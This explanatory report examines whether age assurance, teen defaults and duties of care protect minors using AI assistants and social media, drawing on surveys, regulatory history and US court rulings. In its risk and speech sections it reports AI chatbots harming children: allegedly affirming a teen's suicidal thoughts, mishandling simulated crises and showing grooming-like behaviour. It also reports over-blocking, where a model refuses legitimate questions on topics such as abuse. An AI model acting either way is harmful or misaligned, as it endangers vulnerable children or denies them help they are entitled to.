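# Do age-based defaults and duty-of-care rules protect young users of AI assistants?

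## The three kinds of rule and how protection is measured

Governments and technology companies use three main kinds of rule to protect minors (people under 18) online: age checks, safer default settings for young users, and duties that make companies legally answerable for harm they could have foreseen. Lawmakers designed most of these rules for social media and pornography sites, and have since begun to extend them to AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) and AI companions (chatbots that people use mainly for a personal or romantic relationship). Whether the rules protect anyone is largely a question of fact, but people who argue about it often rely on different facts.

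### Age assurance, defaults and duties of care

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Online it usually takes one of three forms. Age verification relies on a document or an official or bank record. For example, the user photographs a driving licence or logs in to a bank that confirms the account holder is an adult. Age estimation works from a trait such as the face or voice, usually through a selfie. Age inference, which companies also call age prediction, guesses age from account data and behaviour, without the user doing anything. Many sites already collect behavioural data for recommendations and advertising, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) points out, but a new account has no behaviour to analyse. Typing in a date of birth proves very little, so the UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance from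 services that allow pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, judges a method by its accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness.

A protective default is a safer setting that applies unless someone changes it, such as making new social media accounts visible only to approved friends. An age-tiered default depends on the user's age group. For example, a video app might switch off autoplay by default only for under-18s. AI companies bundle such settings into a teen version, an assistant with different rules, features or parental controls for users the company believes are under 18. Organisations that deploy an assistant can also set defaults. For example, a school can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a pupil types anything.

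A duty of care is a legal obligation on a provider to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to its users. The operator of a public swimming pool, for example, has to look for hazards without needing a statute that lists every one, and then put up depth signs or hire lifeguards as the risk requires. Online duties of care work the same way, and a regulator or a court decides afterwards whether the company did enough.

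These measures depend on one another. A teen default applies only to users the service recognises as teens, so a 15-year-old who passes for 25 gets the adult product. A company can avoid this problem by giving everyone the protected version until they prove they are adults, but then adults bear the burden of the age check. Age assurance only sorts users by age, and any protection comes from what the service does with the result. A duty of care may require both an age check and a safer default, as well as measures that don't depend on knowing a user's age, such as testing a model for dangerous advice before release.

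How hard children try to get round an age check also depends on what happens after it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute distinguishes "blocking", where minors lose access altogether, from "safer defaults", where they keep a modified service. Minors have more reason to get round a block than a default that leaves the experience largely intact. Results from pornography sites, which block minors, may therefore not apply to a teen version of an assistant.

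### A short history

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Many services set a minimum age of 13 instead, and the most popular AI chatbots still do. The UK's Children's Code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, covers everyone under 18 and expects high-privacy settings by default. Parliament then wrote duties of care into the Online Safety Act 2023, whose child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Rules for chatbots followed in 2026, when a California law on companion chatbots came into force. In March 2026 the law firm RPC noted in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation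 of AI chatbots* (2026) that the Online Safety Act did not cover many standalone chatbots.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

On a social feed, someone else makes the harmful post, the company's software decides who sees it, and a moderator can take it down for everyone. An AI assistant writes the harmful text itself in reply to one child, so there is nothing to remove in advance. The company has to change how the model behaves or filter its replies as it produces them.

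Children also use social media and AI assistants differently. Of the UK 8- to 17-year-olds on social media, Ofcom (2026) found that 65% mainly read, watch, follow or like, and about a third share, comment or post. To use an assistant, a child has to write, and may disclose a worry that a feed would not have prompted them to share, with nobody else in the conversation to notice or report it.

The length of a test conversation also matters. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations across ten AI systems and rated 1,800 replies to antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant views. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) reports that about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems were rated high-risk, and that harmful replies became more likely as the conversation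 went on. These replies tended to reinforce conspiracy theories and seldom encouraged violence outright. The conversations ran to ten prompts at most and no children took part, so the study provides little evidence about what children encounter in ordinary use. The rise in harmful replies over a conversation is still a good reason to distrust safety tests that ask only one question.

An assistant also adapts to its user, which makes it hard to define where "safe use" ends. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the invented example of a pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. Each reply could be harmless on its own, but the pupil might come back with every quarrel and stop talking to the people involved.

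The same adaptability makes an assistant useful for learning. It can explain a step again in other words, or practise French at the pupil's own level. A blunt restriction on assistants could therefore set back a child's schooling, which few people would say of blocking a pornography site. Anyone proposing such a restriction has to justify that loss.

### How many minors use them

Ofcom's research of November 2026 gives the best current figures for the UK. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* attributes the 81% to ages 11 to 17, which appears to be a mistake, since the other accounts of the survey give 8 to 17. The share was 64% among 2,081 adults in Great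 Britain, according to bdnews24.com's *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions* (2026), a Bengali news report on the same research. Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily and 82% weekly; 53% use them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

An earlier Ofcom report, covered by DIGIT, found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI. The later figure is 25 points higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier one describes children who say they use "AI" and the later one counts anyone who tried a chatbot within six months.

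Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) gives a better breakdown by single year of age, based on a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. A minimum age of 13 has little effect in practice when more than half of 11-year-olds have ignored it.

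### The main risks

The most serious risk is advice on self-harm or suicide. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies, opens with the case of a boy who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had affirmed his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm. Eating disorders raise a similar problem, since an assistant can turn a wish to lose weight into a personal fasting plan, with calorie counts and tips for hiding it from parents.

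Sexual content can come through explicit role-play, advice or images. Just over a third of the 13- to 17-year-olds in Ofcom's survey had role-played with a chatbot, bdnews24.com reports. That figure includes any request for the chatbot to act as a person or character, and it does not measure how much of the role-play was sexual. Minors can also be victims of someone else's use. Saha and colleagues cite a 17-year-old in Spain whom police investigated over fake nude images of 16 classmates.

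Emotional dependence means that a child comes to need the chatbot for comfort or decisions, at the expense of other people. The survey evidence for it is only suggestive. The Star's *My child says an AI chatbot is their friend* (2026) describes a poll for Vodafone of 2,000 UK children aged 11 to 16. Of those who had used a chatbot, 31% would describe it as like a friend, and 24% had asked it for advice on difficult situations. *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), from the charity Internet Matters, reports similar results from a separate survey of 1,000 children, in which 23% of users had sought advice and 15% would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person. A child can see a chatbot as like a friend without depending on it. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) also notes early research suggesting that companions may ease loneliness, so the same habit could help one child and harm another.

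The last and most ordinary risk is that a pupil who gets the answer without the effort may not learn the material. In the studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, children copied generated text into their creative writing and asked for complete answers before attempting a task. Children also went quiet when classmates used AI answers to dismiss them. A filter for dangerous content would not prevent any of this, because a correct answer to a homework question contains nothing dangerous.

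### Five levels of evidence

When someone says that a rule "works", the claim may rest on any of five kinds of evidence.

Compliance is whether the company did what the rule demands, such as writing the risk assessment, installing the age check or paying the fine. It is the easiest to observe, so regulators start there. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that a regulator needs a code before it can measure a company's response, and must measure before it can enforce. He added that the aim was to change behaviour, not just to count fines. Ofcom's investigation of Novi shows how compliance differs from changed behaviour. It began in January 2026 and concerns age checks for pornographic material on Novi's AI companion service, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom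 investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). A finding either way would settle whether Novi broke the law, but would not show how many of those users were children.

Recognition of minors is the share of under-18s whom the service treats as under 18. An age check can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor, and reducing one error usually increases the other.

Product behaviour is what the assistant does when a tester posing as a teenager asks for something dangerous. Saha and colleagues cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and referred the user to support in only 10%. Researchers can run such tests quickly and repeat them exactly. But a scripted conversation may differ from one with a real child, and a company can tune its product to a known test.

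Exposure is whether children actually encounter harmful material or contact. Researchers mostly measure it by asking children, so the results depend on memory and on what each child counts as harmful. The measurement has to cover every service a child uses, because restricting one assistant may send teenagers to a less restricted one. This is called displacement. When it happens, exposure on the first assistant falls, but total exposure may stay the same or rise.

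Harm is the outcome the rules exist to prevent, such as injury, an eating disorder, abuse, lasting dependence or missed schooling. Exposure may or may not lead to harm. The worst harms are rare and have many causes, so a study needs very many children to detect a change.

A benefit measured at one level can be smaller at the next. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 minors use an assistant, and in a month 100 of them would get a seriously harmful reply. The service recognises 800 of the 1,000 as minors, and its teen version halves their risk. If the recognised minors are typical, they account for 80 of the 100 cases, and the teen version prevents 40, leaving 60. But if the unrecognised minors are the most determined to have these conversations and account for 40 of the 100 cases, the teen version prevents only 30, leaving 70. A test of the product would show the same 50% improvement either way.

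Most research does not measure harm. Across 100 studies, Saha and colleagues found that countermeasures for most risks had only been proposed. Researchers had built few of them and evaluated even fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The most common evidence on a new law is a survey before it and a survey after. Ofcom did this around July 2025, when the child-safety duties took effect. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds still recalled at least one form of harmful content within a four-week period. The law may have failed, but exposure might also have risen without it, or publicity about the law might have made children quicker to label something harmful. A fall would have been just as hard to interpret,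 because children change apps and companies change products for reasons unrelated to the law.

What a researcher needs is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and that usually means a control group: similar children whom the rule does not cover. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is simple:

effect = (change in the group under the rule) − (change in the control group)

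Suppose exposure falls from 70% to 63% in a country with a new law, and from 68% to 64% in a similar country without one. The before-and-after drop in the first country is 7 percentage points, but exposure fell 4 points in the second country without a law, so the law might explain only the other 3. If exposure had instead stayed at 70% in the first country and risen 5 points in the second, the law would seem useless from the before-and-after figure alone, but the same calculation would indicate that it might have prevented a 5-point rise.

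This assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. A good control group is hard to find because a national law usually covers every child in the country on the same day. Researchers can compare teenagers just below an age limit with those just above it, but friends of 15 and 16 share phones and group chats, so a limit on one group can affect the other. Comparing countries has a similar problem, because a company that redesigns its product for one country may release the new version everywhere, including the control country.

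## The case for duties of care, teen versions and age limits

Supporters of protective rules fall into two camps. Children's-rights groups, online-safety regulators and OpenAI want companies to admit minors on safer terms. The Australian and UK governments want social media companies to turn away under-16s, and some campaigners want AI companion companies to turn away all minors. Both camps accept some age limit, but they disagree about the age and which services it should cover. The charity 5Rights, for example, calls blanket social media bans "misguided", but in *Access limitations must be part of age-appropriate design* it also asks regulators to keep under-13s off personalised services, including AI chatbots.

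### The argument for safer access

The argument starts from a company's control over its service. Woods and Perrin (2019) set it out early and in full in *Online harm reduction*, four years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Woods is a professor of internet law, and Perrin is a former official who helped to create Ofcom. They compare a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park, where the owner decides how the place works. The company writes the software and the terms of service, and chooses how much to spend on enforcing them. It also knows far more about the service than outsiders do, because it changes the software constantly and researchers can't see most of the changes. Woods and Perrin conclude that the company should answer for the reasonably foreseeable risks of its choices.

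This argument depends on the claim that design choices substantially affect how much harm occurs. That is easier to defend for an AI assistant than for a social media feed, because the company's own model writes what the child reads. But the company's control is incomplete, because training influences the model's replies without determining each one.

Children and parents have no say in the design. A 13-year-old who dislikes autoplay can only accept the product as it is or go without it. Many people also don't realise that free apps make money from data (70% in research cited by Woods and Perrin). Parents can turn on parental controls, but in Australian research that the government cited when it introduced its age limit, 95% of caregivers called online safety one of their toughest parenting challenges. Supporters argue that families can't protect children well enough on their own, even with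 better information and tools. The Australian figure shows that parents struggle, but a trial in which good controls failed would be stronger evidence for that claim.

If most people keep the settings they are given, whoever picks the default decides what most children experience. 5Rights wants companies to switch off risky features for younger teenagers and make them available as users get older. The UK government used the same reasoning for 16- and 17-year-olds, citing an Ofcom experiment on a mock platform in which 95% of participants kept the protective defaults. The argument holds only if teenagers also keep the defaults on real apps, where friends may give them reasons to change the settings.

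Legal responsibility is supposed to make companies act early. When a child comes to harm, most of the cost falls on the family, the school and the health service, and little on the company. Woods and Perrin want to return that cost to the company, on the "polluter pays" principle. They describe a cycle borrowed from pollution control. The regulator agrees a test for a particular harm, the company measures the harm and spends money to reduce it, and then both check whether it has fallen. If it hasn't, the regulator can impose penalties. The company chooses the method, so the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the product changes.

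5Rights' *UK moves to tackle addictive features* complains that ministers are still dealing with one feature at a time, five years after the Children's Code told companies to put children's interests first. Molly Rose Foundation's *A spotlight on social media bans* (2026) calls for a stronger duty of care, with Ofcom tracking platforms against annual harm figures, so that a company could not claim compliance while children remained at risk. These proposals depend on a regulator being able to measure harm reliably, and on penalties being large and likely enough to change a company's plans. By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under the Online Safety Act, but its fines totalled little more than £4 million, a trivial sum for the largest platforms.

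Age-based protections reach only the users a service identifies as children, so the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, a group of independent regulators, supports age assurance. 5Rights agrees, but insists that companies must also remain responsible for children who get past the check.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues for giving teenagers safer access to ChatGPT, and compares keeping them away from AI until adulthood with asking an earlier generation to avoid search engines until 18. When OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, body image and romantic role-play. The company reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This supports the claim that teenagers would lose something if they were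 excluded, but it doesn't measure how much they learn, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT to study could still have a dangerous conversation with it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping these users, so its case needs independent evidence that the safeguards work.

### The argument for age limits

Supporters' first argument for age limits is precaution. Woods and Perrin quote the UK government's definition of the precautionary principle, under which it applies when there is good reason to expect harm but too much uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence. Social media plausibly meets those conditions. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges that heavy use is correlated with poor mental health but that nobody has established whether one causes the other. Its expert panel's preliminary view was that negative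 effects are small on average, with known harms among high-risk young people. Supporters can reply that a small average effect may hide severe harm to a few, and that today's 12-year-olds will have grown up before the long-term studies finish.

Precaution justifies a ban only if the possible harm is serious and greater than the harm a mistaken ban would do. Governments say much more about the first harm than the second. The same UK document quotes a young person who says social media helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they can't come out to anyone in real life, and a mistaken ban could do such a child a lot of harm. Woods and Perrin draw the opposite conclusion from the same principle, which in their view lets a risky business carry on under supervision and protects it from politicians who would ban things in a panic. The principle is a good reason to act before the science is settled,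 but choosing between a ban and a duty of care requires comparing their downsides.

Campaigners who want to bar minors from AI companions have a similar argument. The department cites research by Common Sense Media and others that found grooming-like behaviour on romantic companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. It also includes an account from the helpline Childline, with details changed, in which a 13-year-old girl says sexual role-play with an AI character felt more real than much more explicit material she had seen online. The case for a complete bar depends on whether the simulated relationship itself harms children. If the harm comes mainly from the sexual content, a reliable filter could remove that content and leave the rest of the product open to them.

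Supporters also point to the companies' record. Announcing the UK ban in June 2026, in *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, the technology secretary told Parliament that the companies had had "countless opportunities" to keep children safe. In a speech to the Australian parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, Ware said that successive governments had let platforms regulate themselves and that the platforms had failed.

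This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises, but a weaker one against an enforced duty of care, because the UK's child-safety duties had been in force for less than a year when Kendall announced the ban. Australia introduced its age limit before it had a general duty of care. The *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024) promised that duty as a separate law, partly because harms "don't simply switch off" at 16. Supporters who favour a ban over a duty need to show that companies would keep failing even under serious enforcement.

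The most distinctive argument for a common age limit is about collective action. A family that keeps its child off social media may exclude the child from conversations their classmates are having. If all the families kept their children off, much of that exclusion would disappear, but no single family can arrange this.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn and colleagues measured this kind of trap among US college students, using offers with real money at stake. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* gives the main figures. Students who used social media would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok. But the same group would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. The two averages together imply that being without TikTok while everyone else has it is about $79 worse than nobody on campus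 having it:

$55 (loss from leaving alone) + $24 (gain from everyone leaving) = $79

So each student has a reason to stay, even though the group would prefer to leave. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) adds that the average amount students would pay for a campus-wide shutdown rises to $43 when non-users are included. Fear of missing out was the reason students most often gave for staying on a product they wanted everyone to lose.

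Findings about college students may not apply to 13-year-olds, but some evidence from children fits the same pattern. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study about a social media ban, a 12-year-old girl expected the ban to work because "if it banned everyone then you wouldn't be left out". The UK government ran a four-week pilot with around 300 teenagers, some of whom gave up social media apps completely while others had a daily limit or an overnight curfew. Many reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated or feared missing out, as we would expect from this argument when one teenager cuts back and the rest of the class doesn't.

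Both governments hope that a common rule will change what is normal. The stated aim in the Australian speech is a "new normative value", under which social media is no longer the defining feature of growing up. Kendall said the UK ban was as much about future generations as about today's children, many of whom would inevitably get round it. This hope assumes that enough children will stay off social media for abstaining to seem ordinary, which may require high compliance. The college students would still pay $39 for TikTok when fewer people on their campus used it, so a ban that many children evade could leave the others still wanting accounts. In Australia, half of surveyed 10- to 15-year-olds kept at least one account, according to the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI).

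A ban is also only one way to change a norm. *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design* (2026) describes teenagers who follow norms they privately reject because each assumes the others accept those norms. It proposes building platforms with different norms. The collective-action argument is weaker still for AI assistants, which work just as well when none of a child's friends use them. A pupil who doesn't use one might worry about falling behind classmates who use it for homework help, but would not lose touch with them.

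### What the UK heard and decided

The UK government consulted the public from 2 March to 26 May 2026. Through the consultation and accompanying polls, it heard from 116,211 people, including more than 54,000 parents and 14,000 children. Of the parents who responded to the consultation, 90% supported a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026) explains that anyone could fill in the online form, so parents with strong views were probably more likely to take part. Kendall reported that support was about three-quarters in a separate, representative survey.

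Children were more likely than parents to think the benefits of social media outweighed the risks (40%, compared with 11% of responding parents). Only 19% of the children and young people supported a minimum age of 16 for every platform, while 47% wanted under-16s to keep access to some platforms and 34% opposed age restrictions. The government has said that two-thirds of young people want under-16s kept off at least some platforms, which appears to combine the 19% and the 47%. However, about four in five did not support a limit across all platforms.

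The government announced its decision on 15 June. It argued that the major platforms combine rapid posting, algorithmic recommendations and other features in ways that create particular risks for children, and that companies had not improved their platforms enough or quickly enough. It also wanted to respond to parents and reset expectations. It compared the change with society's view that alcohol isn't appropriate for children. Strong public demand is a legitimate reason for a democratic government to act, but it is not evidence that a ban will reduce harm.

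The policy combines ideas from both sides. Under-16s will lose their accounts, while 16- and 17-year-olds will get protective defaults that they can switch off, including a block on access between midnight and 6am. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose defaults for the older group to avoid a "cliff-edge" at 16, where a teenager would go from no access to the full adult product in a day. Children will still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, without the sexual features, partly because respondents valued these chatbots for finding information and learning.

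Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and the ban is due to start on 26 May 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), it will probably cover platforms including YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and Facebook, but not messaging apps. Parliament still has to debate and vote on the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UK to Ban Social Media for Under 16s From May* (2026).

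### The dispute between safer access and exclusion

Supporters of safer access say that a ban removes the reason to improve the product. 5Rights' *UK ban on social media platforms should be first step* argues that a ban may change who gets in but not "what is waiting for children inside". Those children would include 16- and 17-year-olds, as well as younger ones who evade the age check. A company that officially has no users under 16 has little reason to build a good service for 14-year-olds, and building one might look like an admission that they are there. CRIN's *UK: A social media ban protects platforms, not children* argues that if lawmakers deal with the harm by removing children, the company can leave its business model unchanged.

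The objection assumes that companies improve child safety mainly because the law recognises children as users. Its strength also depends on how lawmakers draft the ban. A ban that named specific companies would give them no reward for redesigning their products. The UK plans to define the restricted services by their features, such as infinite feeds and recommendation algorithms, so a platform that removed enough of them could in principle admit under-16s again. The duties in the Online Safety Act will also continue to apply. Companies may well decide, however, that winning back younger users is not worth giving up their most profitable features.

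Supporters of exclusion have a similar objection to teen versions. The UK government says that it does not accept unsafe products for children offline and cannot accept them online. On that view, a company should show that a product is safe for children before offering it to them, and adding a few filters to an adult product isn't enough. The "teen" label could also do harm if parents who would have refused the adult version take it as a promise of safety and stop checking. This objection holds only if the teen version is still seriously unsafe and either attracts children who would otherwise have stayed away or makes parents less careful. If the same teenagers would have used the adult version anyway, even a modest improvement would leave them better off.

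5Rights proposes independent certification of risky products and features before they reach the market, which could partly answer both objections. Companies could admit teenagers only after proving that their teen version was safe. But certifiers would need tests that predict what happens in long, private conversations with real children, and they would have to repeat those tests whenever a company changed its model.

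## The case against age checks and broad duties

A teen version of an AI assistant needs some way to identify teenagers, which usually means checking adults too. Most critics of age-based rules start from this point. They include civil-liberties groups, some computer scientists and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. They don't all want the same thing. Critics who worry about stolen passport data might accept a better-designed age check, while those who think a 15-year-old has a right to read about contraception might object even if no data ever leaked.

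### Privacy and exclusion

Ohio passed a law in 2023 that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens a social media account. A platform can't tell who needs consent until it knows everyone's age, so adults have to prove theirs too, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in its case summary, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. NetChoice complains that the law makes Ohioans' free-speech rights depend on "their willingness to hand over their most sensitive, personal data".

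According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the most common age checks require either an image of the user's face or a name, email address or phone number. Users often give this data to a company they have never dealt with, and they can't realistically refuse. When the age limit is below 18, some of these users are children. For example, a 16-year-old has to hand over the same data as an adult to show that an under-16 rule doesn't apply.

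Some of this data has already leaked. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the breach may have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals about age. Even a service that estimates age from a selfie will misjudge some users, and if it asks for ID to settle their appeals, it will hold ID documents too.

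A much larger breach followed in September 2026. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a dark-web marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, and that the ID-checking firm IDScan then confirmed that someone may have copied its customers' data. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) presents the breach as the privacy disaster that opponents of online age checks had predicted. It is weaker evidence for their case than the Discord breach, because IDScan's clients include cannabis retailers, gun stores and banks, and many of the scans probably came from shop counters rather than websites checking users' ages. But it shows how much one breach can expose when a single company stores documents for many others.

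*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods by how reliably they establish age and how much unintended harm they cause. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on technical analysis and published studies.

| Method | Reliability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification | High | High |
| Age estimation | Low to medium | Medium to high |
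| Age inference | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Parental controls | High, if parents turn them on | Low |

Age inference requires nothing from the user, but it gives companies a reason to collect and keep more data about everyone. Only about 16% of adults in an Australian survey were comfortable with it. This matters for AI assistants because companies such as OpenAI rely on age inference, and people tell assistants things they would not post in public.

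Lueks and colleagues recommend trying parental controls on the child's own device first, then a check that runs on the device and sends the service only the result, and then a cryptographic credential. They advise against having an outside company check users just before they enter a site, because that company usually learns which site they are visiting. They favour gentler methods mainly because children can get round the intrusive ones too, for example by asking an adult to pass the check for them. But for material that the law forbids companies to supply to minors, such as pornography, they want at least a credential, because parental controls give the company no proof that anyone checked the user's age.

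Age checks can also exclude people who lack photo ID. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also less likely to have the right document. A service can offer another option, such as a face scan, but the people with the fewest documents may then have to give up the most privacy.

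Supporters of age checks have a good technical reply to the privacy objection. A bank or government office that already knows a person's date of birth can issue a digital credential to their phone. When a website asks for proof of age, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the owner is over 18, or in a given age band, and reveals nothing else. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't learn where the credential is used, and the website can't use the proof to recognise a returning visitor. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for credentials of this kind.

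The reply describes what companies could build more accurately than what they use now. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that systems with strong technical privacy guarantees were not yet widely deployed. Lueks and colleagues add that a simplified age wallet on trial in five EU countries doesn't guarantee that a user's visits stay unlinkable. Better cryptography also does little for people without a bank account or official papers, who may have nobody to issue them a credential.

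Researchers can try to measure how often age-check data leaks and how many people the checks shut out, but how much risk and inconvenience adults should accept for children's sake depends on values. People may also answer that question differently for themselves than for others. In a 2025 UK poll, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% said they would prove their own age to use social media.

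### Speech and access to information

Critics also argue that a vague duty to protect children will push companies to block too much. California's design code, a 2022 law modelled on the UK's Children's Code, allows fines of up to $2,500 per child for each negligent violation, so one violation affecting 100,000 children could cost $250 million. A company faces no fine for hiding a harmless page about contraception. If it can't tell what the law prohibits, it has a strong incentive to block more than the law requires.

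Over-blocking is most likely to affect subjects that some adults consider unsuitable for children, such as sexual health, gender identity and abuse. Lueks and colleagues report that schools have already blocked information on such subjects, and that authorities in some countries have censored material on reproductive health in the name of child protection. An AI company could easily over-block by training its model to avoid a whole subject, and this would be hard to notice. A child who asks whether a relative's behaviour counts as abuse might then get a polite refusal.

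Lawmakers can avoid this problem by aiming a duty of care at design features such as autoplay, or by writing it so that failing to help a child also counts as a breach. A regulator could then test an assistant for both harmful answers and failures to help, by asking it for self-harm methods and for advice about an abusive parent. The critics' objection is strongest against laws that punish only one of these errors.

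Some of this disagreement is about who should decide what a teenager reads. After a court upheld Ohio's consent law, the Ohio Attorney General welcomed the ruling as a win for parents over social media companies (*Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case*, 2026). But parents' and children's interests can conflict. Lueks and colleagues warn that parental controls may harm LGBTQ+ children who are looking for support they don't want their parents to know about. So the method with the lowest side effects overall could be among the worst for these children. Researchers can measure how many teenagers lose access to useful information this way, but that wouldn't settle how much authority a parent should have over a 15-year-old.

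### What US courts have decided

In the United States these objections become constitutional arguments, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The blog Techdirt warned at the time that such rules were unlikely to stop at pornography, as Masnick (2026) recalls in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment*. The ruling didn't settle whether age verification is constitutional for social media, where minors can lawfully read most of the content.

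NetChoice has fought many of the later laws through facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law rather than block one use of it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the challenger has had to show that a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. That requires working out everything the law covers, which NetChoice has repeatedly failed to do.

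California's design code is the most important example for duties of care. In March, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) revived the code's age-estimation requirement because NetChoice hadn't provided enough evidence against it. Many of the revived provisions took effect on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *April 3 Update* (2026). The ruling kept the injunction against the code's limits on using children's data and on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) because the wording was too vague. An earlier injunction still blocks the duty to assess and mitigate the risk that children see harmful material, which is the part of the code closest to a broad duty of care.

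Both supporters and opponents of California's code can cite this decision in their favor. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the code, describes the decision as the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's sweeping challenges. But *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) notes that the terms the judges found vague, including "best interests" and "well-being", also appear in other states' codes. Those codes may now be easier to challenge.

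Ohio won a more direct victory in June. According to Internet Cases, a legal blog, the Sixth Circuit held that the consent law restricts speech based on its content but still passes strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court also held that NetChoice couldn't assert the rights of minors, because its commercial interest in their engagement conflicted with their welfare. The reasoning is less secure than the result because, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), one judge wrote the lead opinion, another agreed only with the outcome and wrote separately, and the third dissented. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that in October NetChoice was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

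In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) called the Ohio decision an unusual setback for NetChoice. It looked less unusual after 15 October, when the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that requires age checks for all users and parental consent for under-16s. NetChoice had not given the judges a full list of its members that the law covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The judges did not decide that every use of the law would be constitutional, so a narrower challenge with better evidence could still succeed. The court has also allowed Florida to enforce its restrictions on children's social media use, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

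Critics also partly won in Nebraska, where a federal judge in June blocked the state's age-verification and parental-consent rules but let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*). Two other rulings over the summer favoured the states. Texas may require parental permission for most app downloads while lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). In August a judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

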